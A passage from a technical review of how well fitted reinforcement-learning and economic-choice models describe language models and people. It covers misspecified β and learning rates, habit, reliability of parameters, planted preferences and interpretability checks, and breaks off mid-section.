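Wang and colleagues may be right that the agents chose too rigidly, but the fitted β of 4.998 does not measure how rigid they were. The low learning rates are also doubtful, because the fit may have changed α to compensate for being unable to raise β. In their closing section, they acknowledge that a richer choice model might show that the high β is a result of misspecification.

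The team's later experiment, in which the better planet changed during the run, shows how much the answer depends on the model. Adding κ, the strength of imagined feedback about the unchosen planet, lowered β for all three language models when the odds changed in random order:

| Agent | β, simple model | β, with κ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
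| People | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A loss counted as −1 in this experiment, so a win and a loss differed by 2. Each β is therefore equivalent to a β twice as large in a model that counts losses as 0. On that scale, the simple model's estimates for the language models are 14 or more, far above the earlier limit of 5.

The estimates fall when κ is added because a single win then changes the values of both planets. If both values start at 0, a win creates a gap of α(1 + κ) between them instead of α, so a smaller β is enough to explain why the agent stays. In this second paper, Wang and colleagues warn that β can become a "catch-all for missing structure".

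### Habit mistaken for uneven learning

Leaving a habit term out of the model can also distort the fitted learning rates. Suppose an agent values two machines at 0.5 each and learns equally from wins and losses, with an α of 0.3 and a β of 3. It also has a habit that adds 1 to the log-odds of repeating its last choice. After a win on X, the log-odds of choosing X again are 1.45, a probability of 81 percent. After a loss, they are 0.55, or 63 percent.

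In a model without the habit, a loss has to make X less attractive than Y, but this agent still prefers X after one. To reproduce both percentages with the same β, the model would need an α⁺ of 0.97 and an α⁻ of −0.37. Since a learning rate can't be negative, the fitted α⁻ moves toward 0, and an agent that learns equally from wins and losses appears to ignore its losses.

In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) tested this on simulated agents that had a learning rate of 0.5 for every outcome and a habit of repeating choices. Fitting a model with two learning rates and no habit term gave clearly different rates, as Katahira had shown in earlier work. They also simulated agents that learned more from wins and had no habit. Fitting a model with one learning rate and a habit term to those agents' choices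 wrongly indicated a habit. Fitting a hybrid model with two learning rates and a habit term gave the right explanation in both cases.

They then ran two versions of the task, with 143 people in each. In one version, people saw only the outcome of their own choice. Fitting the model without a habit suggested that they learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones. This difference shrank when the researchers added a habit based only on the last choice, and disappeared when they let the habit build up over several choices (p = 0.59). In the other version, people also saw what the unchosen option would have paid. Their apparent confirmation bias remained when the model included the one-choice habit, but disappeared when it included the gradual one. A repetition term that covers only the previous choice, like ρ in the exploration models, may therefore be too weak a control.

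Uneven learning may still be real in some cases. When Sugawara and Katahira refitted two published datasets, the asymmetry held in one but not the other. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the reverse causal link, in which confirmatory learning itself leads people to repeat choices despite contradictory evidence. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) report that a later meta-analysis detected both processes in people.

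The question is still open for language models. A gradual habit could produce much of what the casino experiments found, including the reversed rates for the unchosen machine. It might also explain why the asymmetry disappeared for somebody else's choices, since an agent forms a habit only from its own choices.

An experimenter can test a language model for habit directly by adding several earlier visits to machine X to its history and marking their payoffs as hidden. A value learner gets no prediction error from these visits, so its preference should not change. An agent with a habit should become more likely to choose X.

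### Flexible networks as a ceiling

All these checks depend on someone thinking of the right alternative model. If a flexible neural network trained on the same choices predicts new choices much better than the cognitive model does, the cognitive model is missing some regularity, even if no one has worked out what it is. If the two predict equally well, the remaining errors may be random.

Luo and colleagues compared how well the standard model and seven networks predicted people's choices on the horizon task. They used a pseudo-R², the share by which a model reduces the prediction error of random guessing. The standard model scored 0.217, and the networks, which were given each player's identity, scored between 0.312 and 0.385.

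Much of this gap probably reflects differences between people. Without the players' identities, the networks correctly predicted 81.1 percent of choices in short games and 73.1 percent in long ones. The standard model, with one set of parameters for everyone, correctly predicted 80.7 and 73.2 percent. Runs of a single language model don't differ from each other the way people do, so a similar gap in its choices would be stronger evidence that the fitted model has the wrong learning rule.

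Large networks can find missing structure, but they don't explain it. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses networks with so few units that a researcher can plot their entire memory. In three tasks done by animals, networks with one to four units predicted choices better than more than 30 conventional models. In a control with agents simulated from a known model, the networks predicted choices about as well as the true model did, but no better.

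The plots revealed details that the conventional models lacked. When one monkey's choice went unrewarded, the fitted network moved that option's value toward the value of the other option, whereas a standard model with forgetting would have moved it toward zero. Adding this update to a conventional model made its predictions almost as good as the network's.

Tiny networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject before they beat the conventional models. That many trials would be a lot for a patient, but an observer can easily collect them from a language model. With too few trials, the network may predict worse than a simple model, so a small gap in accuracy between the two doesn't prove that the simple model is right.

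If the provider reveals answer probabilities, the observer can calculate the ceiling without a network. Suppose that after a certain history the agent chooses X with probability 0.9. Even a perfect model of the agent can't have an average log-likelihood above −0.325 on that choice, because the agent samples its answer at random. A fitted model that gives X probability 0.7 averages −0.441. The difference of 0.116 comes entirely from the model's error, and averaging such differences over many histories measures the total misfit.

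### Letting a program search for the model

Researchers can also have a computer propose the cognitive models. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and keeps those that score best. Programs scored higher for accurate predictions and simple code. People and four language models provided the data by playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots.

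The discovered programs predicted choices in new games much better than a model the researchers had adapted by hand from the literature on human players. They did as well as a recurrent neural network at predicting people and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and better than the network at predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1. The program discovered for people predicted the language models' choices less well than the programs discovered for those models, even after the researchers refitted its parameters to those choices. So the structure of the human model, not just its parameter values, was wrong for language models.

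The simplest good programs all learned values and tracked the opponent. The program for humans counted how often the opponent made each move. The programs for the Gemini models counted what the opponent did after each previous move, and the program for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table. This difference could explain why these three models beat the more complex bots more often than people did.

The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses about the agents, not as established mechanisms. One reason for this caution, according to *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), is that an automated search can find different programs that behave identically. The search is therefore most useful for finding a rival model that a researcher would have missed, but an experiment is still needed to distinguish the rival from the researcher's own model.

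### When prospect theory does not fit

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, asked whether prospect theory describes language models at all before interpreting its parameters. They gave seven models a set of lottery choices that economists had designed for people, and estimated risk preference, loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities. They considered a fit reliable if the predicted probability of each choice was off by at most 0.20 on average and the pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. These are five of the results:

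| Model | Loss aversion λ | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.909 | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.000 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.499 | 0.134 | 0.225 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both tests. Qwen2.5-14B's estimated loss aversion (λ) was the closest of the seven models to the human benchmark of 2.63, so someone who looked only at the parameters would have called it the most human-like in this respect, even though the theory described its choices badly. Passing both tests doesn't guarantee a meaningful estimate. Qwen2.5-7B passed with a λ of 0.010, at the edge of the permitted range, which taken literally means that potential losses had almost no effect on its choices.

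Pseudo-R² can be low even when the model is right, if the agent's choices are close to random. For an agent that always chooses at 60:40, a model that predicts those probabilities perfectly has a pseudo-R² of only about 0.03. The average error is better evidence of a wrong model, and Llama's error of a third is very large.

Still, the misfit may come from the choice rule rather than from prospect theory itself. The study's rule had no β, so the exponent on money also had to account for how consistently the agent chose. The rule predicts that an agent will take $10 over $5 only 72 percent of the time with an exponent of 0.5, but 99 percent of the time with an exponent of 1. The fit therefore favors a higher exponent for an agent that reliably prefers more money, even if the agent dislikes risk. Refitting with a β would show how much of the misfit comes from the choice rule.

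### Planning in the two-step task

A wrong model can be especially misleading when its name describes an ability. Psychologists use the two-step task to distinguish agents that plan from agents that repeat what worked. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the task, the agent first chooses between A and B. This choice leads to one of two second-stage states, where the agent chooses again and may win money. A leads to state 1 in 70 percent of trials and to state 2 in the rest, and B does the reverse.

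Suppose an agent chooses A, lands in state 2 and gets a reward. A model-free agent, which strengthens whatever action came before a reward, becomes more likely to choose A. A model-based agent uses its knowledge of the task to look ahead. It becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to state 2.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a recurrent network with a model-free method, yet it showed the second pattern. They took this as evidence that the frozen network had learned a model-based way of learning. But *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had already shown by simulation that model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based" in some versions of the task.

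One such strategy is a fixed rule of choosing B if state 2 has recently given rewards. An agent following this rule switches to B after the win in the example without looking ahead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task in which A occasionally starts leading mostly to state 2 and B to state 1. The fixed rule then gives the wrong action, while a planner can adapt.

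Ji-An and colleagues trained a new network in a similar way and examined how each outcome changed its preference between the first two actions. The changes resembled Bayesian inference about which state was currently the good one, rather than model-based reinforcement learning. If the good state produces a win with probability 0.8 and the other state with probability 0.2, a win in state 2 or a loss in state 1 multiplies the odds that state 2 is the good one by four. A learner that keeps a separate value for each state would change only the value of the state it had visited.

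Even the Bayesian description wasn't exact, because the same outcome could change the same preference by different amounts depending on what had happened earlier. Ji-An and colleagues studied their own network, so they didn't prove that the 2018 network worked this way. But their result shows that the usual behavioral pattern can't establish that a network plans.

With a language model, an experimenter can change the rules in the prompt after many ordinary trials, for example by stating that A now usually leads to state 2. A planner should change its first choice before it receives another reward. An agent that follows the old rule would need to see new outcomes before changing its choice.

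### A whole history or a running value

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an agent summarizes past outcomes in one value, V, for each option, and no longer needs those outcomes once it has updated V. A transformer, however, can still use any earlier outcome in its prompt.

A step-by-step description can still fit a network that reads the whole history. If the network gives each older outcome a little less weight, it will choose exactly as if it had updated V after every trial. The description fails when the network reinterprets old evidence. For example, if the network notices on trial 50 that the odds changed on trial 30, it can ignore the first 29 outcomes and average the rest. A learner that kept only V can't do this, because the old outcomes are already mixed into it.

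An observer can test whether V is an adequate summary of the payoff history by writing two histories that should produce the same V. With an α of 0.3 and a starting value of 0, a payoff of 100 followed by 0 gives a V of 21, and so does a payoff of 0 followed by 70. If the rest of the prompt is the same, an agent that follows the rule should choose the machine equally often after both histories. A reliable difference would show that the agent uses information from the history that V leaves out.

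The rock-paper-scissors programs suggest that a step-by-step description can work for some language models, but only with a much larger memory. Each program received one round at a time and carried its memory forward to the next. For Gemini and GPT-5.1, that memory included a table of 27 values and the record of the opponent's moves. A model with two or three values would have left out most of that memory.

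The recurrent network in that comparison also processed the games one round at a time, so the comparison couldn't show whether processing the whole history at once would have predicted the choices better. Luo and colleagues tested both kinds of network, and the best of each scored almost the same, 0.382 and 0.385. But those networks predicted people's choices after only four earlier trials. Repeating this comparison on long histories from a language model would be more informative.

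### When a wrong model is still useful

Every model in this field is wrong to some degree, but a wrong model can still be good enough for many uses. It can forecast choices in the same task, and it can help detect changes in behavior. If the estimated learning rate α changes sharply after a provider updates a language model, the language model's behavior on the task has changed, even if α never described how it learns.

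Comparisons between agents are less safe. In the study with changing planets, Wang and colleagues recommend interpreting differences between agents fitted with the same model rather than the size of any one estimate. This works only if the model is wrong about every agent in roughly the same way. But in their own results for the random order, DeepSeek had a higher β than GPT-5.2 in the simple model (7.5 against 7.0) and a lower one in the model with κ (2.5 against 3.8). The conclusion about which agent chooses more strictly therefore depends on what the model assumes about the planet the agent didn't visit.

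DeepSeek's weak response to losses appears in both models and in the raw switching rate, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. A habit could explain part of it, so it may be wrong to say that DeepSeek fails to learn from losses. But in a similar task, we can expect DeepSeek to stay with an option that has stopped giving rewards.

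## Checking whether an estimate describes a lasting trait

DeepSeek's weak response to losses appeared under two choice models, but it may still depend on one prompt. Before calling it a trait, an auditor would want to see it again on another day, in a version of the task about restaurants instead of planets, and in a different kind of learning task. The auditor would also want to see it in real work, for example in DeepSeek repeatedly retrying a fix that doesn't work.

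Repeating a task measures retest reliability. Rewording the task, with the same rules and payoffs, shows how much an estimate depends on phrasing. Using a different task that should involve the same trait shows whether the estimate transfers. The hardest test is whether the estimate predicts behavior people care about. Estimates from people have often had reasonably good retest reliability but done badly at transferring to other tasks and predicting such behavior.

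### Retest studies in people

Psychologists usually measure retest reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

At an ICC of 1, each person's second estimate is the same as their first. At 0, a person's first estimate doesn't help predict whether their second will be high or low.

Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, tested people twice, five weeks apart. A bandit task had 69 participants, and a reversal task, in which the better option kept changing, had 47. The researchers also simulated 100 participants whose parameters never changed, which shows how high an ICC the task and the fitting method could produce. These are the ICCs from hierarchical fits:

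| Parameter | Bandit, people | Bandit, simulated | Reversal, people | Reversal, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after gains | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Learning rate after losses | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Inverse temperature | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Part of the unreliability comes from fitting the model, since even perfectly stable people would show a reliability of only about 0.6 for the learning rate after gains. But reliability was well below the simulated level for the real participants on every parameter. They may have approached the task differently the second time. They may also never have followed the update rule, which the simulated participants followed exactly.

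Simple counts were more reliable than the fitted learning rates. In the bandit task, the ICC was 0.53 for the rate of staying after a win and 0.48 for the rate of switching after a loss. Personality questionnaires given to the same people had ICCs between 0.67 and 0.93. The reversal task has essentially the same rules as the later planet experiment, in which the better planet changed during the run. A single person's learning rate after gains in that task is therefore nearly useless for describing that person, even if the group average is sound.

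Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, found higher reliability in 50 people tested two weeks apart. In a bandit task with four options and drifting odds, the ICC was 0.60 for the reward learning rate and 0.63 for the punishment learning rate. Fitting both sessions together, with the correlation between sessions estimated as part of the model, gave higher values of 0.71 and 0.85. Schaaf and colleagues tried a similar joint fit on their own bandit data and got correlations of only 0.15 and 0.08, so the joint fit can't fully explain the higher reliability.

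Mkrtchian and colleagues then used the parameters from the first session to predict choices in the second. The predictions gave people's actual choices an average probability of 42 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A person's own parameters predicted their choices better than other people's parameters did, but not detectably better than the group's average parameters, even though the learning rate had a respectable ICC. In a gambling task with stated odds, risk aversion had an ICC of 0.78, and people's own parameters did predict better than the group average.

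The largest of these studies, by Pike and colleagues, retested 115 of its 548 participants on all five tasks after two weeks. Average reliability was 0.43 with separate fits for the two sessions and 0.64 with a joint fit. One task had much lower reliability than the rest, with three of its four parameters at zero under either method.

### The same parameter in different tasks

A learning rate can be reliable within one task and still not be a general trait of the person. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was correct 70 percent of the time. In the second, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes. The correct box held a coin 75 percent of the time,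 the other was always empty, and the correct box sometimes switched. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, from feedback that was always correct.

The average learning rate after good outcomes was 0.22 for the butterfly task, 0.77 for the box task and 0.07 for the button task. Learning rates differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The models also differed between tasks, and the one for the button task included working memory. Working memory probably accounted for most of the fast learning in that task, so the rate of 0.07 describes only the remaining learning.

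The fastest learners in one task were not reliably the fastest in the others. For good outcomes, learning rates in the butterfly task were weakly related to those in each of the other tasks, but rates in the boxes and buttons tasks were unrelated. For bad outcomes, the relationship between boxes and buttons was slightly negative, though this could have been due to chance. These two tasks call for opposite responses to a bad outcome. An unrewarded button is certainly wrong, so a player should react at once, while the correct box is empty a quarter of the time, so a player should be more patient. Someone who adapts well to both tasks will therefore have a higher learning rate after bad outcomes in the buttons task than in the boxes task.

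Eckstein and colleagues also simulated agents that used identical parameters in all three tasks. Fits to the simulated choices revealed the link between tasks, so the fitting method alone can't explain why the link was weak in people.

Pike and colleagues found the same lack of transfer. Only parameters resembling an inverse temperature were related across tasks, and their strongest correlation was 0.23, or 0.35 in a joint fit. Two of the tasks had a learning rate, and the two rates weren't related, although one came from the task with the poor retest results. Grouping the parameters by task described the retest data better than grouping them by the trait they were supposed to measure, but neither grouping fitted well.

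The parameters were also poor predictors of mental health. Their correlations with symptoms were around 0.1 at best, so a parameter accounted for at most about 1 percent of the variation in symptoms between people. Most participants weren't patients, and the link might be stronger among patients.

### Why an AI agent can repeat itself perfectly

When a person gets the same estimate in two sessions two weeks apart, the estimate has held despite changes in mood and practice at the task. A language model doesn't go through comparable changes between sessions, and at temperature 0 with the same payoffs, it should make nearly the same choices. A program that always picks X would also be perfectly repeatable.

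An experimenter can also raise the ICC for language models by running each model more often. Suppose that learning rates vary across models with a variance of 1. The wording of the task shifts each model's rate by a different amount, which adds a variance of 1, and estimates from single runs vary around the shifted rate with a variance of 4. With one run per session and the same wording in both sessions, the ICC is 2/6, or 0.33. Averaging 100 runs per session reduces the run-to-run variance to 0.04 and raises the ICC to 0.98. But if the second session uses a different wording, the ICC with 100 runs is only 1/2.04, or 0.49, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.50.

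The meaning of a high ICC also depends on what counts as an individual. In the first planet task, Wang and colleagues treated the runs of each language model as individuals and found that the learning rate was highly reliable. But runs of one model under the same condition differ only by chance, so the high reliability can't reflect differences in their traits.

For language models, rewording a prompt is therefore a more informative test than repeating it. Lin calls prompts with the same meaning but different wording "parallel forms". Translation is a demanding kind of rewording. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models questionnaires repeatedly in English and Chinese. Most models answered consistently within each language, with GPT-5.4 among the most consistent. Changing the language altered a model's profile more than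 repeating the questionnaire did, but the profiles still differed enough to tell the models apart. A fitted parameter such as a learning rate might be more or less sensitive to translation than questionnaire answers are.

Some evidence on transfer between tasks comes from *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 54 open-weight language models on 13 psychological tasks, sorted into five groups such as working memory and cognitive control. The study predicted a model's score on one task from its general level on the other twelve, then tested whether adding its average on tasks from the same group improved the prediction. The same-group average didn't help reliably more than an average from a random group of the same size. It should have helped more if the five groups captured real abilities of language models.

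These were mostly accuracy scores, so the study doesn't show that fitted learning rates fail to transfer. The main dimension the scores shared was closely tied to model size. Two fitted parameters could also be correlated across language models only because larger models do better on both tasks, so a test of transfer should compare models of similar ability.

### Why published learning rates can't be compared directly

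Readers of the casino and planet experiments might conclude that Claude learns much faster from wins than later models do. Schubert and colleagues reported learning rates of 0.87 and 0.10, and Wang and colleagues reported rates between 0.09 and 0.33. But much else differs besides the agent:

| | Schubert and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Claude 1.3 | DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 |
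| Learning rates in the equation | two, for good and bad surprises | one |
| Starting values | the average reward | 0 |
| Prior for the learning rate | nearly flat, each run fitted alone | shared by 200 runs, pulling them together |
| Inverse temperature | weak prior, no cap mentioned | capped at 5 |
| Choices | 96, spread over four pairs of machines | 100, all between the same two planets |
| Odds of winning | three combinations, fitted together | two combinations, fitted separately |
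| Sampling | temperature 0 | four settings |

A single learning rate fitted to an agent with rates of 0.87 and 0.10 would probably fall between the two, so the equation alone might explain much of the gap.

The starting values assumed for X and Y affect the estimated learning rate. In the casinos, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the average reward is 0.5. If an agent first chooses X and wins, X's value moves ahead of Y's by α when both started at 0, but by only α/2 when both started at 0.5. With the same β, the second model therefore needs twice the learning rate to give the same probability of choosing X again.

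If the first choice loses and the starting value is 0, the prediction error is also 0, so the model predicts even odds for the next choice whatever the learning rate. With a starting value of 0.5, an α of 0.3 and a β of 3, the model predicts only a 39 percent chance that the agent will choose X again. If the agent usually chooses X again anyway, fitting the model to its choices lowers the learning rate for losses. So for an agent that tends to repeat its choices, starting from the average reward pushes the fitted α⁺ up and α⁻ down, which is the direction of the published asymmetry. This doesn't prove that the casino result is an artifact, but refitting both sets of choices with both starting values would show how much the starting value contributes to it.

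Refitting simulated choices on shared tasks, as Pike and Robinson did for the patient studies, removes differences that arise because studies used different equations. But it assumes that people would bring the same parameters to a new task, and Eckstein and colleagues found that they don't. Someone studying language models can avoid this assumption by running all the agents on the same task and fitting the same model to their choices, though the resulting comparison applies only to that task.

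### Preferences planted by instruction

None of this shows whether an estimate is right, because nobody knows the true learning rate of Claude or DeepSeek. One solution is to give a model a known trait and check whether the fitted estimate matches it. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instructed three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) to adopt 23 preference profiles with known numerical targets, then estimated those numbers from how the models played three games.

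In each game, the language model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose strategy was given in the prompt. Both players received ten tokens per round and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, this was the number of tokens to contribute. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. In the collective-risk game, the players risked losing part of their remaining tokens if their joint contribution was too small. In the resource game, the number was the effort they spent extracting from a shared stock that could collapse. Each game also had an environmental outcome, which the players saw but never earned anything from.

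Apart from a constant, the value of an outcome to the agent was

U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE

where X is the agent's earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The material weight θₘ sets how much earnings matter, and altruism θₐ sets the partner's share of that weight. A positive θₑ means that the agent dislikes inequality, a negative one means that it likes it, and θᵥ is the environmental weight. To keep the weights separate from β, the sizes of θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ have to add up to 1.

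Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 to the agent and 0.8 to the partner, and the agent cares only about earnings. Contributing costs the agent 0.5, so it is worthwhile if θₐ is above about 0.38. The experimenter can narrow down θₐ by varying the returns.

A selfish-looking choice can also come from poor planning. Abels and colleagues therefore fitted five behavioral parameters alongside the preferences: the inverse temperature, a discount factor for future rounds, the probability of looking only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and a lapse rate. Each combination of model, game and profile provided up to 1,400 episodes from 500 scenarios, 100 of them repeated ten times to measure how much the choices varied. The researchers also gave the models 15 questionnaire-style tasks, such as dividing money between themselves and another person, and estimated the same preferences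 from the answers.

The estimates followed the targets closely overall. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 for the questionnaire tasks. The averages for particular targets were more uneven:

| Intended weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from questionnaire tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
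| Material 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| Material 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| Material 1/2 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| Material 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Inequality −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |

The method easily distinguishes an agent told to care only about money from one told to ignore it, but in the games it hardly distinguishes a target of 1/3 from one of 1/2. The correlations don't show this because the targets range from −1 to 1, and getting the extremes right is enough for a high correlation.

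They also hide large differences between games. For the profile told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the resource game. An auditor who used only the resource game would have concluded that this agent cared more about other things than about the environment.

The resource game may be less informative because extracting less can both protect the stock and raise a player's own earnings, so the same choice often fits both motives. But when Abels and colleagues fixed the preferences at their targets and fitted only the behavioral parameters, the model predicted choices in new scenarios less well in all three games than when the preferences were free. Noise therefore can't explain all the departures from the targets, although the free preference weights might also be compensating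 for something missing from the equation.

### From questionnaires to play

The study also included a condition without instructions, which is closer to what an auditor faces. In the questionnaire tasks, all three models valued the other person's money about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, their estimated altruism was close to zero and their environmental weights were much lower.

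Abels and colleagues checked whether this difference affected outcomes by using the questionnaire estimates to predict the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language model earned more for itself than the estimates predicted. Trouble with planning ahead can't explain this, because there is nothing left to plan for in the last round. The result is a strong reason to doubt that a discount rate or altruism score from a money questionnaire describes what an agent will do when its goals conflict.

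Estimates from one game were more useful for predicting choices in another game. The researchers applied all the parameters from the first game to the second without refitting, then compared the predictions with those of a perfect planner that followed the instructed profile. The parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the planner did, and did so in every transfer to the collective-risk game. They predicted the resulting payoffs less well, especially in the transfer from the resource game to the public goods game.

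A perfect planner is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because it gives almost no probability to any choice except the one it ranks highest. The average parameters of all the agents would be harder to beat. In the four-option bandit, people's own parameters failed to beat this kind of baseline. Because the 23 profiles are very different, an agent's own parameters would probably beat the average easily. The comparison would be more informative for models without instructions, which differ less from each other.

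### Why an instruction is an imperfect ground truth

When an estimate misses its target in this design, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the translation of the target weights into words, the model's failure to follow the instruction, or the fit. The prompts described the priorities only in words, and a model told to care equally about two things may not understand that as weights of exactly one half each. The right weights also depend on units. Abels and colleagues scaled the environmental outcome so that its possible range was comparable to the range of earnings, but a language model might reasonably value a unit of environment at more or less than a token.

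A hit is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers wrote the profiles in terms of the same four preferences that their equation contains, so the test couldn't show what happens when something else drives an agent, such as loyalty or a wish to please the user. An explicit instruction probably produces a larger and more consistent difference than a disposition acquired in training. It also makes the intended behavior obvious to a model that notices it is being tested. Each profile and each game had only one wording, so the study didn't include the rewording test.

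### Traits put in by training

Training a trait into the weights avoids some of these problems, because the prompt no longer describes the trait. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion. They measured risk aversion by dividing how strongly the model's choices respond to risk by how strongly they respond to return, a ratio that doesn't depend on β.

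| | Target | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly neutral to risk | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| More averse to risk | 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Both estimates miss their targets by about four standard errors, so the misses are unlikely to be sampling error. They are still tiny compared with the difference between the two targets, and far smaller than most of the errors for the instructed profiles. The comparison somewhat favors the method, since the target was a number in the same choice rule that the researchers later fitted. The result shows that a fit can recover a trained preference when the equation is right, but not how well it would recover a trait that training had produced by accident.

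There seems to be no equivalent test for learning rates in language models. The simulated learners in recovery studies follow the fitted equation exactly, and when a network keeps training while it acts, its known step size isn't the correct value of α.

Researchers could run a better test by fine-tuning copies of one language model to imitate simulated learners with different learning rates, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Other copies could imitate learners with equal rates for wins and losses and a strong habit of repeating choices. A second team that didn't know which copy was which would then estimate each copy's parameters, first in the training task, then with new wording, then in a task with different rules. If the team found different rates for wins and losses in the copies trained on habit, the choice model would be mistaking habit for uneven learning. If the team recovered the planted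 rates in the training task but not in the others, the fitting method would be working, but the learning rate would depend on the task as well as the agent.

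## Comparing fitted parameters with interpretability in an audit

A fitted learning rate is an inference about a process that the observer hasn't seen. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also use interpretability methods to look for the process itself, by recording and changing the network's internal activity. These methods are white-box, meaning that they need the weights or the activity, while fitting a choice model is black-box because it needs only prompts and replies. A few studies have used both approaches on the same language model, and they give the best evidence so far on whether the fitted quantities correspond to anything inside the model.

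### Prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B. The model played a simple two-step task. It first went left or right into one of two states, which never gave a reward, and then went left or right again for a reward. Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven.

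A learner that considers only immediate rewards can't learn the first choice, because that choice always pays 0. Q-learning solves this by adding the value of the next state to the prediction error:

δ = r + γ max Q(next state) − Q(current choice)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the learner values going left at 0.2, and going left leads to a state whose best option is worth 1. Then δ is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, so the learner's value for going left rises even though the move brought no immediate reward.

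Q-learning fitted Llama's choices with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729, where lower is better, compared with 2,864 for a myopic version with γ set to 0. Across the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, the typical probability Q-learning assigned to a choice was only about 1.5 percentage points higher. A model of pure repetition scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. A repetition model that can set the habit to zero should never fit worse than guessing, so this one apparently couldn't, which makes it a weak test for habit.

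Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, for all 80 of Llama's blocks. They looked for features that rose and fell with the fitted δ. The best one, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with δ, which is about a third of the variance. This probably overstates the match slightly, since it is the highest of a very large number of correlations. The feature's activity also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the routes halfway through a run.

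The more important result is that when the feature was switched off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make the choices less like Q-learning. This comparison would be more convincing if the control feature were equally active, because a feature that rarely activates has a low correlation and also has little effect when switched off.

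In a second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a grid. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions clearly worse, while switching off control features in the same blocks had little effect. In a third experiment, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Again, some features matched the errors of a step-by-step learner. The features found in the reward tasks may therefore be part of a more general process for learning what comes next.

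These experiments don't measure Llama's learning rate. If a machine's odds are steady, the prediction errors of two learners, one with an α of 0.1 and the other with an α of 0.5, have a long-run correlation of 0.92, because the latest reward dominates both. An internal feature that matches one learner's errors will therefore match the other's almost as well. Correlation also ignores scale, so it can't distinguish a feature that carries δ from one that carries αδ. The experiments support the claim that something like a prediction error influences Llama's choices, but the value of α comes entirely from the behavioral fit.

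### Activity that follows the evidence

For the four-button task, the fitted memory parameter suggested that gpt-oss-20b gave more weight to early results at low reasoning effort and weighted all results about equally at high effort. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* also examined whether the network's activity changed in the same way. Guiomar and colleagues recorded 50 games at each level of effort and averaged the activity over the last five tokens of reasoning in each round. A probe, a simple model trained to read a variable from the activity, predicted the chosen button with an R² above 0.8.

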